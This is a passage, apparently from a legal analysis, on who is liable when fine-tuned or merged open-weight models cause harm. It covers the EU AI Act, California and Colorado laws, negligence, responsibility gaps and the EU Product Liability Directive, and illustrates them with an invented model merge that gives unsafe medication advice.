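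Many open-weight models don't qualify for the exemption. Under the guidelines, a licence may require credit and require derivatives to carry the same or comparable terms, but it can't otherwise restrict use. A ban on commercial use therefore disqualifies a model, as does Llama 4's requirement that very large companies ask Meta for separate permission. The guidelines allow reasonable security measures, such as checking users' identities, as long as they don't unfairly discriminate. It is less clear whether the nurses could admit only clinicians and keep the exemption, since access is supposed to be open to anyone interested.

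The exemption removes the duties most likely to reveal changed values. Technical documentation covers how a provider trained and tested a model, and the information given to other companies covers its intended tasks and use policy. An open-source modifier who crosses the threshold can omit both and publish only a summary of the training data. A reader could learn that Alder-Clinic was trained on 12,000 medical questions and answers without learning that it gives exact doses.

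A hobbyist may not be a provider even above the threshold, because the Act applies to models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity". Releasing a model for free isn't enough to avoid the rules, since a company can give away a model as part of its business. But someone who shares an experiment with no business behind it has a good argument that they aren't a provider.

A firm can also become a model's provider without modifying it. If a model's developer clearly excludes the EU market, and a firm that received the model outside the EU builds it into a product for European customers, the Commission treats the firm as the model's provider. A firm should check for such an exclusion before choosing a model, because it is unclear whether the limit on a modifier's duties would apply to a firm that becomes a provider this way.

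### Changing a high-risk system

Article 25 of the Act is about AI systems, such as a finished recruitment tool, and it has no compute threshold. A person or company becomes the provider of a high-risk system by doing any of the following:

- putting their own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- substantially modifying such a system so that it remains high-risk;
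- changing the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

High-risk systems include those used in recruitment, education and credit, and some safety-related products such as medical devices. A modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it in its assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples can qualify. For example, an employer might retrain a recruitment tool to favour applicants with uninterrupted careers. This would take very little compute, but it could disadvantage many women and undermine the original assessment of bias.

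A system's purpose can change without any training, as when an employer uses a general chatbot to rank job applicants and so turns it into a recruitment system. According to Mayer Brown, the Commission's draft guidance from May 2026 treats a tool for ranking applicants as high-risk if its scores are the main basis for decisions, but not a tool that only looks for discriminatory wording in job advertisements.

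Whether a system is high-risk also depends on how its provider describes it. Under the draft guidance, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable, it counts as high-risk unless the provider excludes high-risk uses. The pharmacy's chat tool is probably not high-risk if the firm behind it advertises it for checking opening hours, but it might qualify as a medical device and fall under the stricter rules if the firm advertises personal advice on doses.

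None of these duties applies yet. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and education start on 2 December 2027, and those for safety components and regulated products on 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirmed the dates in November and noted that they don't depend on whether technical standards are ready.

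Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if someone significantly changes their design afterwards. An employer with a recruitment tool from 2026 should therefore find out whether a fine-tune planned for 2028 would bring it under them.

Once Article 25 applies, the new provider replaces the original one for that system. Under the 2026 regulation, the original provider must help the new one by supplying enough technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failures, and allowing access for testing. But it owes none of this if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A provider can do that with one sentence in its terms, so a buyer who plans to change a system should read those terms first.

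The provider of a high-risk system also needs a written agreement with anyone who supplies a model for it. The exception for free and open-source components doesn't cover general-purpose models. It isn't clear that publishing weights on a hub makes someone a supplier in this sense. If it does, a company could sign an agreement with the nurses' association, but not with the unidentified uploader of Alder-Blunt. This gives the company a practical reason to choose models whose makers it can identify.

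Even if the pharmacy's chat window isn't high-risk, it must be designed so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This duty has applied to chatbot providers since 2 August 2026.

### State laws in the United States

Three California laws that took effect on 1 January 2026 treat modifiers very differently. Anyone who relies on them should check for later amendments.

AB 2013, which requires developers to publish information about their training data, applies to the most modifiers. Its definition of a developer includes people who substantially modify a generative AI system for public use, and substantial modification includes fine-tuning that materially changes what the system does or how well it works. There is no compute threshold. A developer who makes such a system available to Californians, even for free, must post a summary of the training data on their website.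 It must cover the data's sources, how the data serve the system's purpose, whether they include copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer used synthetic data.

If the nurses offered Alder-Clinic to Californians, they would probably have to publish such a summary, which would include the answers that a commercial chatbot drafted. But AB 2013 doesn't count a hospital's medical staff as members of the public, so it wouldn't apply to a version that the nurses offered only to those staff. The nurses could also argue that a set of weights is a component and not a system, although the law's broad definition of AI makes this a weak defence.

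AB 2013 suits small changes better than the EU threshold does, but it covers training data rather than model behaviour. A hobbyist who merges two models or edits out refusals may have no new training data to describe. The law also has no penalty of its own, so enforcement depends on other laws, such as California's rules on unfair competition.

AB 316 stops a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The hobbyist therefore couldn't avoid a claim by arguing that Alder-Mix chose the wrong dose by itself, but he could still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that his merge didn't cause it or that the firm was more at fault. The law creates no duty to test or document anything.

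Chae and colleagues note that the safety disclosures in SB 53, California's law on the most advanced models, mainly apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes later fine-tuning, but a developer only counts as a frontier developer if they have used, or plan to use, that much computing power themselves. The 100-million-token fine-tune uses about 20 million times less than the threshold. Someone who uncensors another company's frontier model is therefore very unlikely to have duties under SB 53, even if the result is more dangerous than the original.

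Colorado took a different approach in its 2024 AI Act, SB 24-205, which covers discrimination in important decisions such as hiring, lending and housing. The act treats anyone doing business in the state as a developer if they deliberately change a system in a way that creates a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination. The employer who retrained the recruitment tool would be an example. A developer of a high-risk system must take reasonable care to protect people from that risk and give documentation to companies that use the system.

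This test depends on the effect of a change, so it could cover a small fine-tune that falls below the EU's compute threshold. But Colorado's legislature postponed the act from February to 30 June 2026, partly to allow time for a rewrite. Anyone subject to it should confirm the current wording and starting date before relying on the 2024 text.

### Ordinary negligence

A modifier who has no duties under any of these laws can still be liable for negligence. The injured person generally has to show that the modifier owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the harm. The rules vary between countries and US states, and courts have had little opportunity to apply them to people who publish modified weights. Strict product liability, including under the EU's Product Liability Directive, has its own rules.

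One well-known way to think about reasonable care comes from the American judge Learned Hand, who in 1947 compared the burden of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Leaving out the precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss.

Suppose testing Alder-Mix on medical questions costs $200, and a serious injury would cost $1 million. The firm knows that pharmacy customers will ask about medicines. If it can foresee a 1 in 1,000 chance of an injury, the expected loss is $1,000, so skipping the test is careless. The hobbyist has no reason to expect that a pharmacy will use his merge. If he can foresee only a 1 in 100,000 chance, the expected loss is $10, and he can reasonably skip the test. Courts rarely have such exact numbers, but the example shows why skipping the same test can be careless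 for one person and not for another.

The hobbyist's position would be worse if he recommended Alder-Mix for health questions, or if he learned about the wrong doses and left the model up without a warning. A clear statement on the model card that it was "not tested on medical questions" would help him. The usual "as is" clause in open licences would help less, because it may limit a claim by the firm, which accepted the licence, but the injured customer never agreed to it.

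Publishing test results warns others about Alder-Clinic's faults and gives them a chance to prevent harm, but a claimant could also use the results to prove that the nurses knew about those faults. Avoiding tests is risky too, because failing to run an easy and obvious one can be careless. The nurses would be in the worst position if they found a serious fault and released the model without mentioning it.

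The hobbyist could also compare himself to a publisher. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A US appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. Weidmann's description of a model as an information tool also supports this comparison. The comparison fits a re-packager, who passes on what someone else made, better than it fits the hobbyist, whose own merge produced the wrong answer.

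Even if tests of both parent models show that the merge caused the wrong dose, the hobbyist could argue that the firm's decision to use an untested model broke the causal link between his merge and the injury. That argument is strong if the firm's use of the model was surprising, but weak if he had invited businesses to build on it.

This problem is harder with uncensored models, because the harm often comes from a criminal's choice. Courts are often reluctant to make one person pay for another's crime, especially if the two had no contact. The crime is much easier to foresee when a maker advertises a model for breaking into other people's systems than when they offer it for writing fiction. The type of loss also matters, and someone who loses money after following a modified model's investment advice will usually have a weaker claim against its maker than someone who is injured.

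| Modifier | Trigger | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of a small fine-tune, merge or edit | Uses no more than a third of the original compute | Normally no model-provider duties under the EU AI Act; other laws still apply |
| Maker of a very large modification | Uses more than a third of the original compute and places the model on the EU market | Documentation, copyright policy and training summary, limited to the change; a representative if based outside the EU |
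| The same maker, with a qualifying open-source release | Meets the conditions of the exemption, and the model has no systemic risk | Copyright policy and training summary only |
| Maker of a very large modification to a model with systemic risk | Uses more than a third of the original compute | The full set of provider duties for the change, plus notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security |
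| Company that changes or rebrands an AI system | Substantially modifies or rebrands a high-risk system, or gives another system a high-risk purpose | Duties of a high-risk provider in the EU, from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Fine-tuner with users in California | Materially changes a generative system for public use | Summary of the training data under AB 2013 |
| Frontier developer in California | Uses more than 10²⁶ operations | Safety disclosures under SB 53 |
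| Developer doing business in Colorado | Deliberately creates a new, foreseeable risk of discrimination | Reasonable care and documentation for high-risk systems under the 2024 text; check the current law |
| Any modifier | Carelessly causes an injury to someone to whom they owe a duty of care | Compensation for negligence; in California, AB 316 rules out the defence that the AI acted autonomously |

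## Deciding who answers when no single configurer can be identified

A modifier's legal duties are of little use to an injured person who can't identify the modifier. Sometimes the maker uses a pseudonym. In other cases, the makers are all known, but nobody can separate what each contributed. Sometimes nobody chose the harmful behaviour, because it appeared only when someone combined changes that were harmless on their own. Finding a name solves only the first of these problems.

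Another invented case contains all three problems. An uploader known only as mergefox combines three fine-tunes of Alder and publishes the result as Alder-Trio. The merge is 40% the nurses' Alder-Clinic; 35% Alder-Coach, which a running club trained to encourage its members; and 25% Alder-Brief, which a student trained to give short answers. A volunteer who uses her real name quantizes the merge, and a firm with six employees builds her copy into a paid running app. A user asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee alongside her blood pressure tablets. She gets a cheerful yes, although combining ibuprofen with some of these tablets can damage the kidneys. She is injured, and her losses come to €60,000.

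### Many hands and responsibility gaps

The "problem of many hands" comes from political theory. Thompson (1980) observed that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible. He argued that the two usual responses, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the whole group, both distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to judge each official by whether they helped cause the outcome and acted willingly, and to examine their excuses one by one.

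Mergefox might say that someone else would have made the same merge, or that nobody could have known how the merged model would answer. Thompson's method can handle both excuses, but the officials he wrote about worked within a state that could order them to explain themselves. Nobody is in charge of Mergefox, the nurses, the running club and the student, who have never met.

Later philosophers distinguish a responsibility void from fragmented responsibility. In a void, several people's acts lead to an outcome that none of them is responsible for. Responsibility is fragmented when different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. In the running app, the club could answer for the cheerful tone and the student for the brevity, while nobody answers for the advice.

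Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea of many hands to computing in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) summarises the four barriers to accountability she identified: many hands, developers who dismiss errors as unavoidable bugs, people who blame the computer, and companies that own software without accepting liability for it. The last barrier takes a different form with open-weight models, because mergefox accepts no liability but also claims hardly any rights in the model.

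In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that the makers and operators of a machine that keeps learning can't predict what it will do, so it is unfair to hold them responsible for its actions. Among his critics, Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that whether a gap exists depends on the duties people attach to a technology, not on the technology itself. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that technology creates no such gap, because our ways of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cover new machines.

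The critics' argument is stronger in the case of Alder-Trio. Matthias was writing about machines that keep learning in use, whereas the weights of a downloaded model stay fixed. Mergefox couldn't have predicted the answer about ibuprofen, but both Mergefox and the firm could have discovered it by asking the model. Nobody chose the bad advice, but both released the model without checking for it.

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, shifted the question of who is accountable from people inside one organisation to chains of separate organisations. They treat accountability as an arrangement in which someone has to explain their actions to a body, such as a regulator, that can impose consequences. This fails if the body picks the wrong party. In their view, some parties don't affect the outcome enough to be responsible, and the rest are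 responsible to different degrees and only for what they control.

Cobbe and colleagues also describe an "accountability horizon", the point in a chain beyond which a party can't see who else is involved. This point is often only one or two steps away. Mergefox doesn't know that the running app exists, and the firm doesn't know who wrote the student's training examples.

Their paper is mainly about AI services, in which a large provider keeps control of the model and its customers depend on it. Open weights partly reverse this, because the firm can test, retrain or replace its downloaded copy of Alder, and the company that trained Alder can't change that copy.

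For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers, including seven open-source contributors. Many acknowledged possible harms but thought someone earlier or later in the chain should deal with them. One compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer uses the pipe for gun barrels. Another, who built translation demonstrations from existing parts, expected the next engineer to deal with bias and considered the client who deployed the service ultimately responsible.

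The interviewees were not a random sample, so the study can't show how common this attitude is. Widder and Nafus link the attitude to modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts that others can use without knowing what is inside. Mergefox treated the three fine-tunes this way, but the parts of a merge are not self-contained, because each changes how the others behave.

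Widder and Nafus instead recommend "located accountability", an idea from the anthropologist Lucy Suchman. People would answer for what they can see and influence from their own position rather than try to foresee every use. Mergefox could not have foreseen a running app but could have told the next person that nobody had tested the merge on medical questions.

### Why a 40% share is not 40% of the responsibility

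The €60,000 could be divided by the shares in the merge, but a share measures how much of each parent's change went into the merge, not what that change did. Under this division, the nurses would pay €24,000, the running club €21,000 and the student €15,000. Merge decomposition could supply the shares even if mergefox had kept them secret.

Suppose each model has one score for how strongly it tends to answer the ibuprofen question and another for how strongly it tends to mention the danger. It answers if the first score is above zero and warns if the second is. Suppose also that merging models averages their scores, weighted by each model's share, which is much simpler than what happens in a real merge.

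| Model | Share | Tendency to answer | Tendency to warn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder-Clinic | 0.40 | +3.0 | +3.0 |
| Alder-Coach | 0.35 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| Alder-Brief | 0.25 | −1.0 | −2.8 |
| Alder-Trio | | +0.6 | −0.2 |

None of the three parent models is dangerous alone. Alder-Clinic answers with a warning, and the other two decline, as Alder does. Alder-Trio has inherited Alder-Clinic's tendency to answer but not its warning.

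If mergefox had left out Alder-Clinic and scaled up the other shares, the merged model would have refused to answer the question. If mergefox had instead left out either Alder-Coach or Alder-Brief, the merged model would have answered with a warning. All three parent models were therefore necessary for the harm.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, quantifies this. It adds the parents one at a time in every possible order and averages the difference each one makes when added. Here the harmful answer appears only when the last parent is added, and each parent comes last in two of the six orders. Each parent's Shapley value is therefore one third, whatever its share in the merge.

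A larger share can even make the harm less likely. If mergefox had given Alder-Clinic 45% and reduced the other two in proportion, the tendency to warn would have risen to about +0.07, and the user would have seen the warning. Dividing the bill by merge shares would have charged the nurses more, even though their larger share made the model safer.

Responsibility depends on more than causal share. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes dividing it according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent the harm. The nurses, the club and the student all contributed, but none of them knew about the merge or could have stopped it. Mergefox did no training, but chose the combination and was the first person able to test it. The firm contributed nothing to the weights, but it knew that injured runners would ask about painkillers, and it could have tested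 the model on such questions or blocked them.

### Who could answer for Alder-Trio

The firm that deploys the model is the easiest party to hold responsible. It chose the model, earns money from the app and can switch the app off, and users know the firm's name. If the firm has to pay for harm, it has a reason to test models before installing them, and it can insure against what the tests miss.

But Cobbe and colleagues warn that rules aimed at people downstream may do little about those responsible for a system's design. Mergefox would have no financial reason to take more care next time, and a firm with six employees may not have €60,000. Still, the firm doesn't need to understand the design. It only has to ask the model the questions that runners ask and reject it if it answers badly. This argument works well for open weights, because the firm's copy won't change between the test and the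 launch. It doesn't help someone who runs Alder-Trio at home, because there is no separate deployer.

One argument for holding the last modifier responsible is that this person made the exact file that caused the harm, which nobody earlier in the chain could have tested. In this case, however, the last modifier is the volunteer, whose quantized copy gives the same answer as the original merge. Makers could also avoid responsibility under this rule by getting someone else to perform a trivial final step.

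The rule works better if it covers the last person who substantially changed the model's behaviour. Here that is mergefox, because none of the models that went into Alder-Trio gives the bad advice, but the user still can't find mergefox.

The company that trained Alder is easy to find and probably the most able to pay. It released the weights knowing that people would alter them, and it can spread the cost of rare accidents over its whole business. But the original Alder declines to answer the ibuprofen question, so the company would be paying for changes other people made to a model it can't withdraw. If developers had to pay for the faults of every derivative, few would release weights. They could still be liable for faults in the unmodified model, and perhaps for harms they could have foreseen and cheaply reduced. This narrower rule would not cover the advice from Alder-Trio.

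The hub could be held responsible when the maker can't be identified. It may be the only party with an email address or connection records for mergefox, and the risk of having to pay damages would encourage it to keep that information. But no hub can test three million repositories for bad medical advice. If it had to pay for harm from any of them, it would probably delete every model it had doubts about, including useful work by careful volunteers.

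A hub could instead be liable only if it ignores a specific warning or refuses a court order to hand over its records. A hub can meet that duty, but this rule leaves the user without a remedy if mergefox signed up with a throwaway address.

Joint and several liability lets an injured person claim the full amount from any party liable for the same damage. Whoever pays can then seek a share from the others. It suits cases in which the makers are known but their contributions can't be separated, because the makers, rather than the victim, have to argue over how to divide the liability.

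The California Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Summers v. Tice* (1948). Two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and a shot hit his eye. He couldn't prove which hunter had fired it, so the court held both liable unless one could show that the shot wasn't his.

The weakness of joint liability is that a party with money may have to pay the share of one without. If mergefox and the firm were both careless, the firm would have to pay the full €60,000 and would probably recover nothing from mergefox. But without joint liability, the loss would fall on the user, who did nothing wrong. Joint liability also doesn't create liability where there was none. The nurses, the club and the student would owe nothing because, unlike the two hunters, they had not been careless.

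Market-share liability comes from another California case, *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell claimed she developed a tumour because her mother took DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage, while pregnant with her. About 200 companies had made the drug, and Sindell couldn't prove which one had supplied her mother. The court let her sue a group of makers that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay damages in proportion to its market share unless it proved it couldn't have made the doses her mother took. If the damages were $1 million, a company with 30% of the market would pay $300,000.

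Over many such cases, each company would pay for roughly the harm it had caused. But this works only because the companies had sold the same drug and most were known. In the Alder-Trio case, a file hash shows exactly which model the firm used, but the model's maker is unknown. The parent models of a merge also aren't competing versions of one product, so a parent's 40% share in the merge can't be treated as a 40% market share.

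The rule would make more sense if the firm had kept no files and had recorded the model only as "uncensored Alder, 4-bit". If five known accounts had published almost identical models under that description, a court could divide the damages among them in proportion to downloads. Even then, download counts would be a poor measure, because automated systems download the same file repeatedly.

A compensation fund could pay the user without anyone finding mergefox or proving fault. Many countries have such funds for people injured by drivers who are uninsured or never found. A fund is the only option that could still compensate the user if the maker stays hidden and the firm goes bankrupt. However, careful firms would help pay for harm caused by careless ones, and paying the user wouldn't reveal what caused the bad advice or correct it.

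The fund could reduce the unfairness by charging more for riskier uses and recovering money from anyone later found responsible. If 10,000 commercial deployers each paid €50 a year, the fund could cover eight injuries like this one, but someone would still have to fix the app.

| Answer | Who pays the €60,000 | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | The firm | It may not have the money, and mergefox has no reason to change |
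| Last modifier | The volunteer, or mergefox if only substantial changes count | The volunteer's change made no difference, and nobody can find mergefox |
| Base developer | The company, but only under the broad version of the rule | Alder itself declines the question |
| Hub as fallback | The hub, if it ignored a warning or withheld its records | Usually nobody pays, and the records may lead nowhere |
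| Joint liability | The firm, which can then claim a contribution from mergefox | That claim is worthless while mergefox stays hidden |
| Market-share liability | Nobody | The model is known, and its parents have no market shares to divide by |
| Compensation fund | The fund, with other deployers' money | Nobody has to explain or correct the advice |

The best arrangement for a commercial app is to make the deployer compensate the user first, let the deployer recover money from careless makers upstream, and use a fund if the deployer can't pay. The user then doesn't have to find mergefox, separate the parent models' contributions, or prove that anyone chose the bad advice.

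### The EU's Product Liability Directive

Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, notes that the problem of many hands has already prompted arguments for strict liability, which doesn't depend on carelessness. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, applies strict liability to software, including AI systems. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public has a right to expect or the law requires. The user of the running app would have to show that a defect caused her injury, but not that the firm skipped a test.

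Article 8 lists who can be liable.

| Party | When it is liable | In the running-app case |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | It developed the defective product or presents itself as the maker | The firm |
| Maker of a component | Its component made the product defective, and the manufacturer built it in or agreed to it | Mergefox, but only if mergefox acted commercially |
| Importer or authorised representative, or a warehousing and delivery company if there is neither | The manufacturer is outside the EU | Nobody, if the firm is in the EU |
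| Substantial modifier | It changed a product outside the original maker's control and then supplied it commercially | A company that retrained and resold the app |
| Distributor | Nobody can identify a liable party in the EU, and the distributor doesn't name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the injured person's request | A shop that resold the app |
| Online platform for sales to consumers | The same failure to name someone, if consumers would think that the platform or a trader under its control supplied the product | Possibly an app store |

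The rule for distributors lets an injured person follow a chain of sellers one step at a time. A username would probably not be enough, because the distributor has to identify a party the injured person can pursue. But the rule fits a hub with free downloads poorly, because a visitor who downloads Alder-Trio buys nothing from a trader, and the page shows that mergefox uploaded it.

Article 2(2) also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The introductory recitals of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) add that uploading such software to an open repository doesn't by itself put it on the market. If a business builds the software into a product, the business is liable instead of the volunteer. Mergefox would therefore owe nothing under the Directive for a hobby project, even if the user learned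 mergefox's name.

A model with restrictions on use may not count as free and open-source software. Even then, the Directive does not cover the model unless someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity.

As under the AI Act, software that is given away can still count as commercial. The recitals treat supply in exchange for personal data as commercial unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. The German draft law is similar, according to *New German Product Liability Regime* (Kociok, 2026). A maker who gates access to a model and uses visitors' email addresses for marketing could therefore lose the protection.

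The company behind Alder probably acts commercially even if it charges nothing for the weights. It can avoid liability by proving that the defect probably didn't exist when it released the model. A record of Alder declining the ibuprofen question would be good evidence.

The Directive has no compute threshold for modifiers. It uses the definition of a substantial modification in product safety law, if there is one. Otherwise, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer didn't foresee in its risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of an existing one or increases the risk. A company that removes a model's refusals using little compute and sells the result could meet this test.

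The modifier might reply that the original developer had foreseen the removal of refusals in its risk assessment. On a literal reading, a thorough assessment by the developer would protect the modifier. The recitals suggest a broader test that includes any change to a product's risk profile, so a court may well reject this argument.

Modifiers can also escape liability by proving that the defect is in a part of the product they didn't affect. This is simple for a repaired bicycle but hard for a fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning can change every weight. The best evidence would be the parent model giving the same harmful answer.

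If several parties are liable, Article 12 lets the injured person claim the full amount from any of them, and the one who pays can seek contributions under national law. The firm can't reduce what it owes the user by blaming mergefox, nor can it exclude its liability in the app's terms. A manufacturer can agree not to seek a contribution from a small software company whose component it builds into its product, but this doesn't affect the injured person's claim.

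The rules on evidence help when nobody can separate the contributions. A court can order the firm to disclose its records once the user has made a plausible case. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. Under the recitals, she need not explain the AI system's specific characteristics. The firm can contest all of this, and it has a defence if scientific knowledge at the time made the defect impossible to discover. That defence looks weak here because one question would have revealed the problem.

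The firm's best argument may be that bad advice is information, which is not a product according to the recitals. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper containing a wrong health tip was not a defective product. The user could answer that the newspaper only printed someone's words, while the app generated the advice in reply to her question. Under the recitals, a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. This favours the user but doesn't settle whether a chatbot's answer is information.

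The Directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and loss of data that isn't used for work. It doesn't cover discrimination, a breach of privacy or a purely financial loss on its own. A derivative that gives one side's account of a border dispute will therefore rarely lead to a claim, though makers of community-aligned models often make such choices.

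An injured person has three years to sue from when they know, or should know, of the damage, the defect and who is liable. The last condition helps people who need time to trace a maker. But the right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury is slow to appear.

The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 set this cutoff, but some summaries, including Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), still give it as 9 December. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. According to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, a substantial modification or update can bring an older product under the new rules, so replacing the app's model in 2027 might bring the app under them.

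Each member state must put the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. By June, Mondaq reported, only Hungary had done so, and ten other countries had published drafts. Mondaq's *Key Changes In The Revised German Product Liability Act* reports that Germany's cabinet adopted a bill in December 2025 that was due to take effect on the deadline. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December 2026, although the responsible department had indicated that it would meet the deadline.

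If a country is late in putting the Directive into national law, an injured person generally can't enforce it directly against a private company and has to rely on existing national law. Claimants should therefore check whether their country's law implementing the Directive is in force.

National law also still governs claims based on carelessness. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in the second half of 2025, according to Micallef Grimaud's *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026). In the United Kingdom, the Law Commission has proposed treating software and AI systems as products, but its consultation runs until 14 January 2027 and its final report is not due until late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

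If the firm is bankrupt and nobody else is liable, Article 8(5) allows but doesn't require countries to pay victims from an existing or new compensation scheme, preferably without public money.

### What a lineage record would have changed

A good record might have prevented the injury. If mergefox had named the parents, the firm could have learned from Alder-Clinic's card that the nurses designed the model for clinicians, not patients. A note that nobody had tested the merge on medical questions would have been another warning.

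After the injury, the record would help investigators find where the fault began. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes how weak record-keeping makes a failure hard to trace and lets each party plausibly blame the others. An expert who had the hash of every parent and the merge settings could rebuild Alder-Trio, leave out one parent at a time and repeat the user's question. These tests would show that Alder-Clinic normally gives the warning, which would help the nurses if anyone accused them. Kociok similarly calls thorough documentation essential for people who modify products, since they have to prove that a defect lies outside their changes.

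The record would not have mentioned the ibuprofen answer, because nobody had seen it. It also couldn't give the firm money to pay the user, or impose a duty on a hobbyist whom the law exempts. If mergefox gave only a username, the record still wouldn't identify anyone to sue.

Some obstacles to accountability would remain even if records were perfect. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists nine kinds of condition under which nobody can be held accountable for AI. Its themes include the inability to trace causes, but also responsibility spread across organisations and people blaming the AI itself. A model tree doesn't show who has a contract with whom or who has agreed to fix a fault. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds that researchers have done relatively little to document such relationships between organisations.

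### Should hubs check who uploaders are?

A hub could require every uploader to prove their identity, keep the name confidential and release it only under a court order. Cobbe and colleagues mention similar "know your customer" checks, common in finance, as a way for AI service providers to learn what their customers intend. Checking uploaders would discourage people from uploading some of the worst models and give injured people a way to find someone like mergefox.

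But some people have good reasons to hide their names. Someone who lives under a government that punishes support for Tibetan independence could face prison for publishing a model that writes about it freely. An employee might want to publish a fix for a fault that their employer denies. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court protected anonymous political leaflets, partly because anonymity shields unpopular speakers from retaliation. A promise of confidentiality may not protect such people enough, because hackers can steal a database of names and a government can demand it.

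Uploaders could also easily avoid identity checks by using somebody else's documents or moving to another hub, as Civitai's users did after its ban. Knowing an uploader's name would often help a claimant less than it seems, because a genuine hobbyist is not liable under the Product Liability Directive, and a negligence claim against someone who gave away an experiment may fail.

Checking everyone's identity would therefore take anonymity away from many harmless volunteers and help few victims. The case for checks is stronger for people who sell models, since they can owe compensation and their customers need to know whom they are dealing with. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires larger online marketplaces to collect traders' names and addresses. A hub could also check the few accounts that receive most of the downloads of uncensored models, but it would have to watch for makers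 who split their work between accounts.

For everyone else, a hub could ask for a stable pseudonym and a working contact address. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people often confuse responsibility with liability and overlook the duty to answer for what they have done. Mergefox could explain the merge, add a warning and publish a signed correction without giving a real name.

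The hub could then mark models whose makers don't reply to messages. Hobbyists could still use them, but a firm that built one into a product would know in advance that it might have to face any claim alone.
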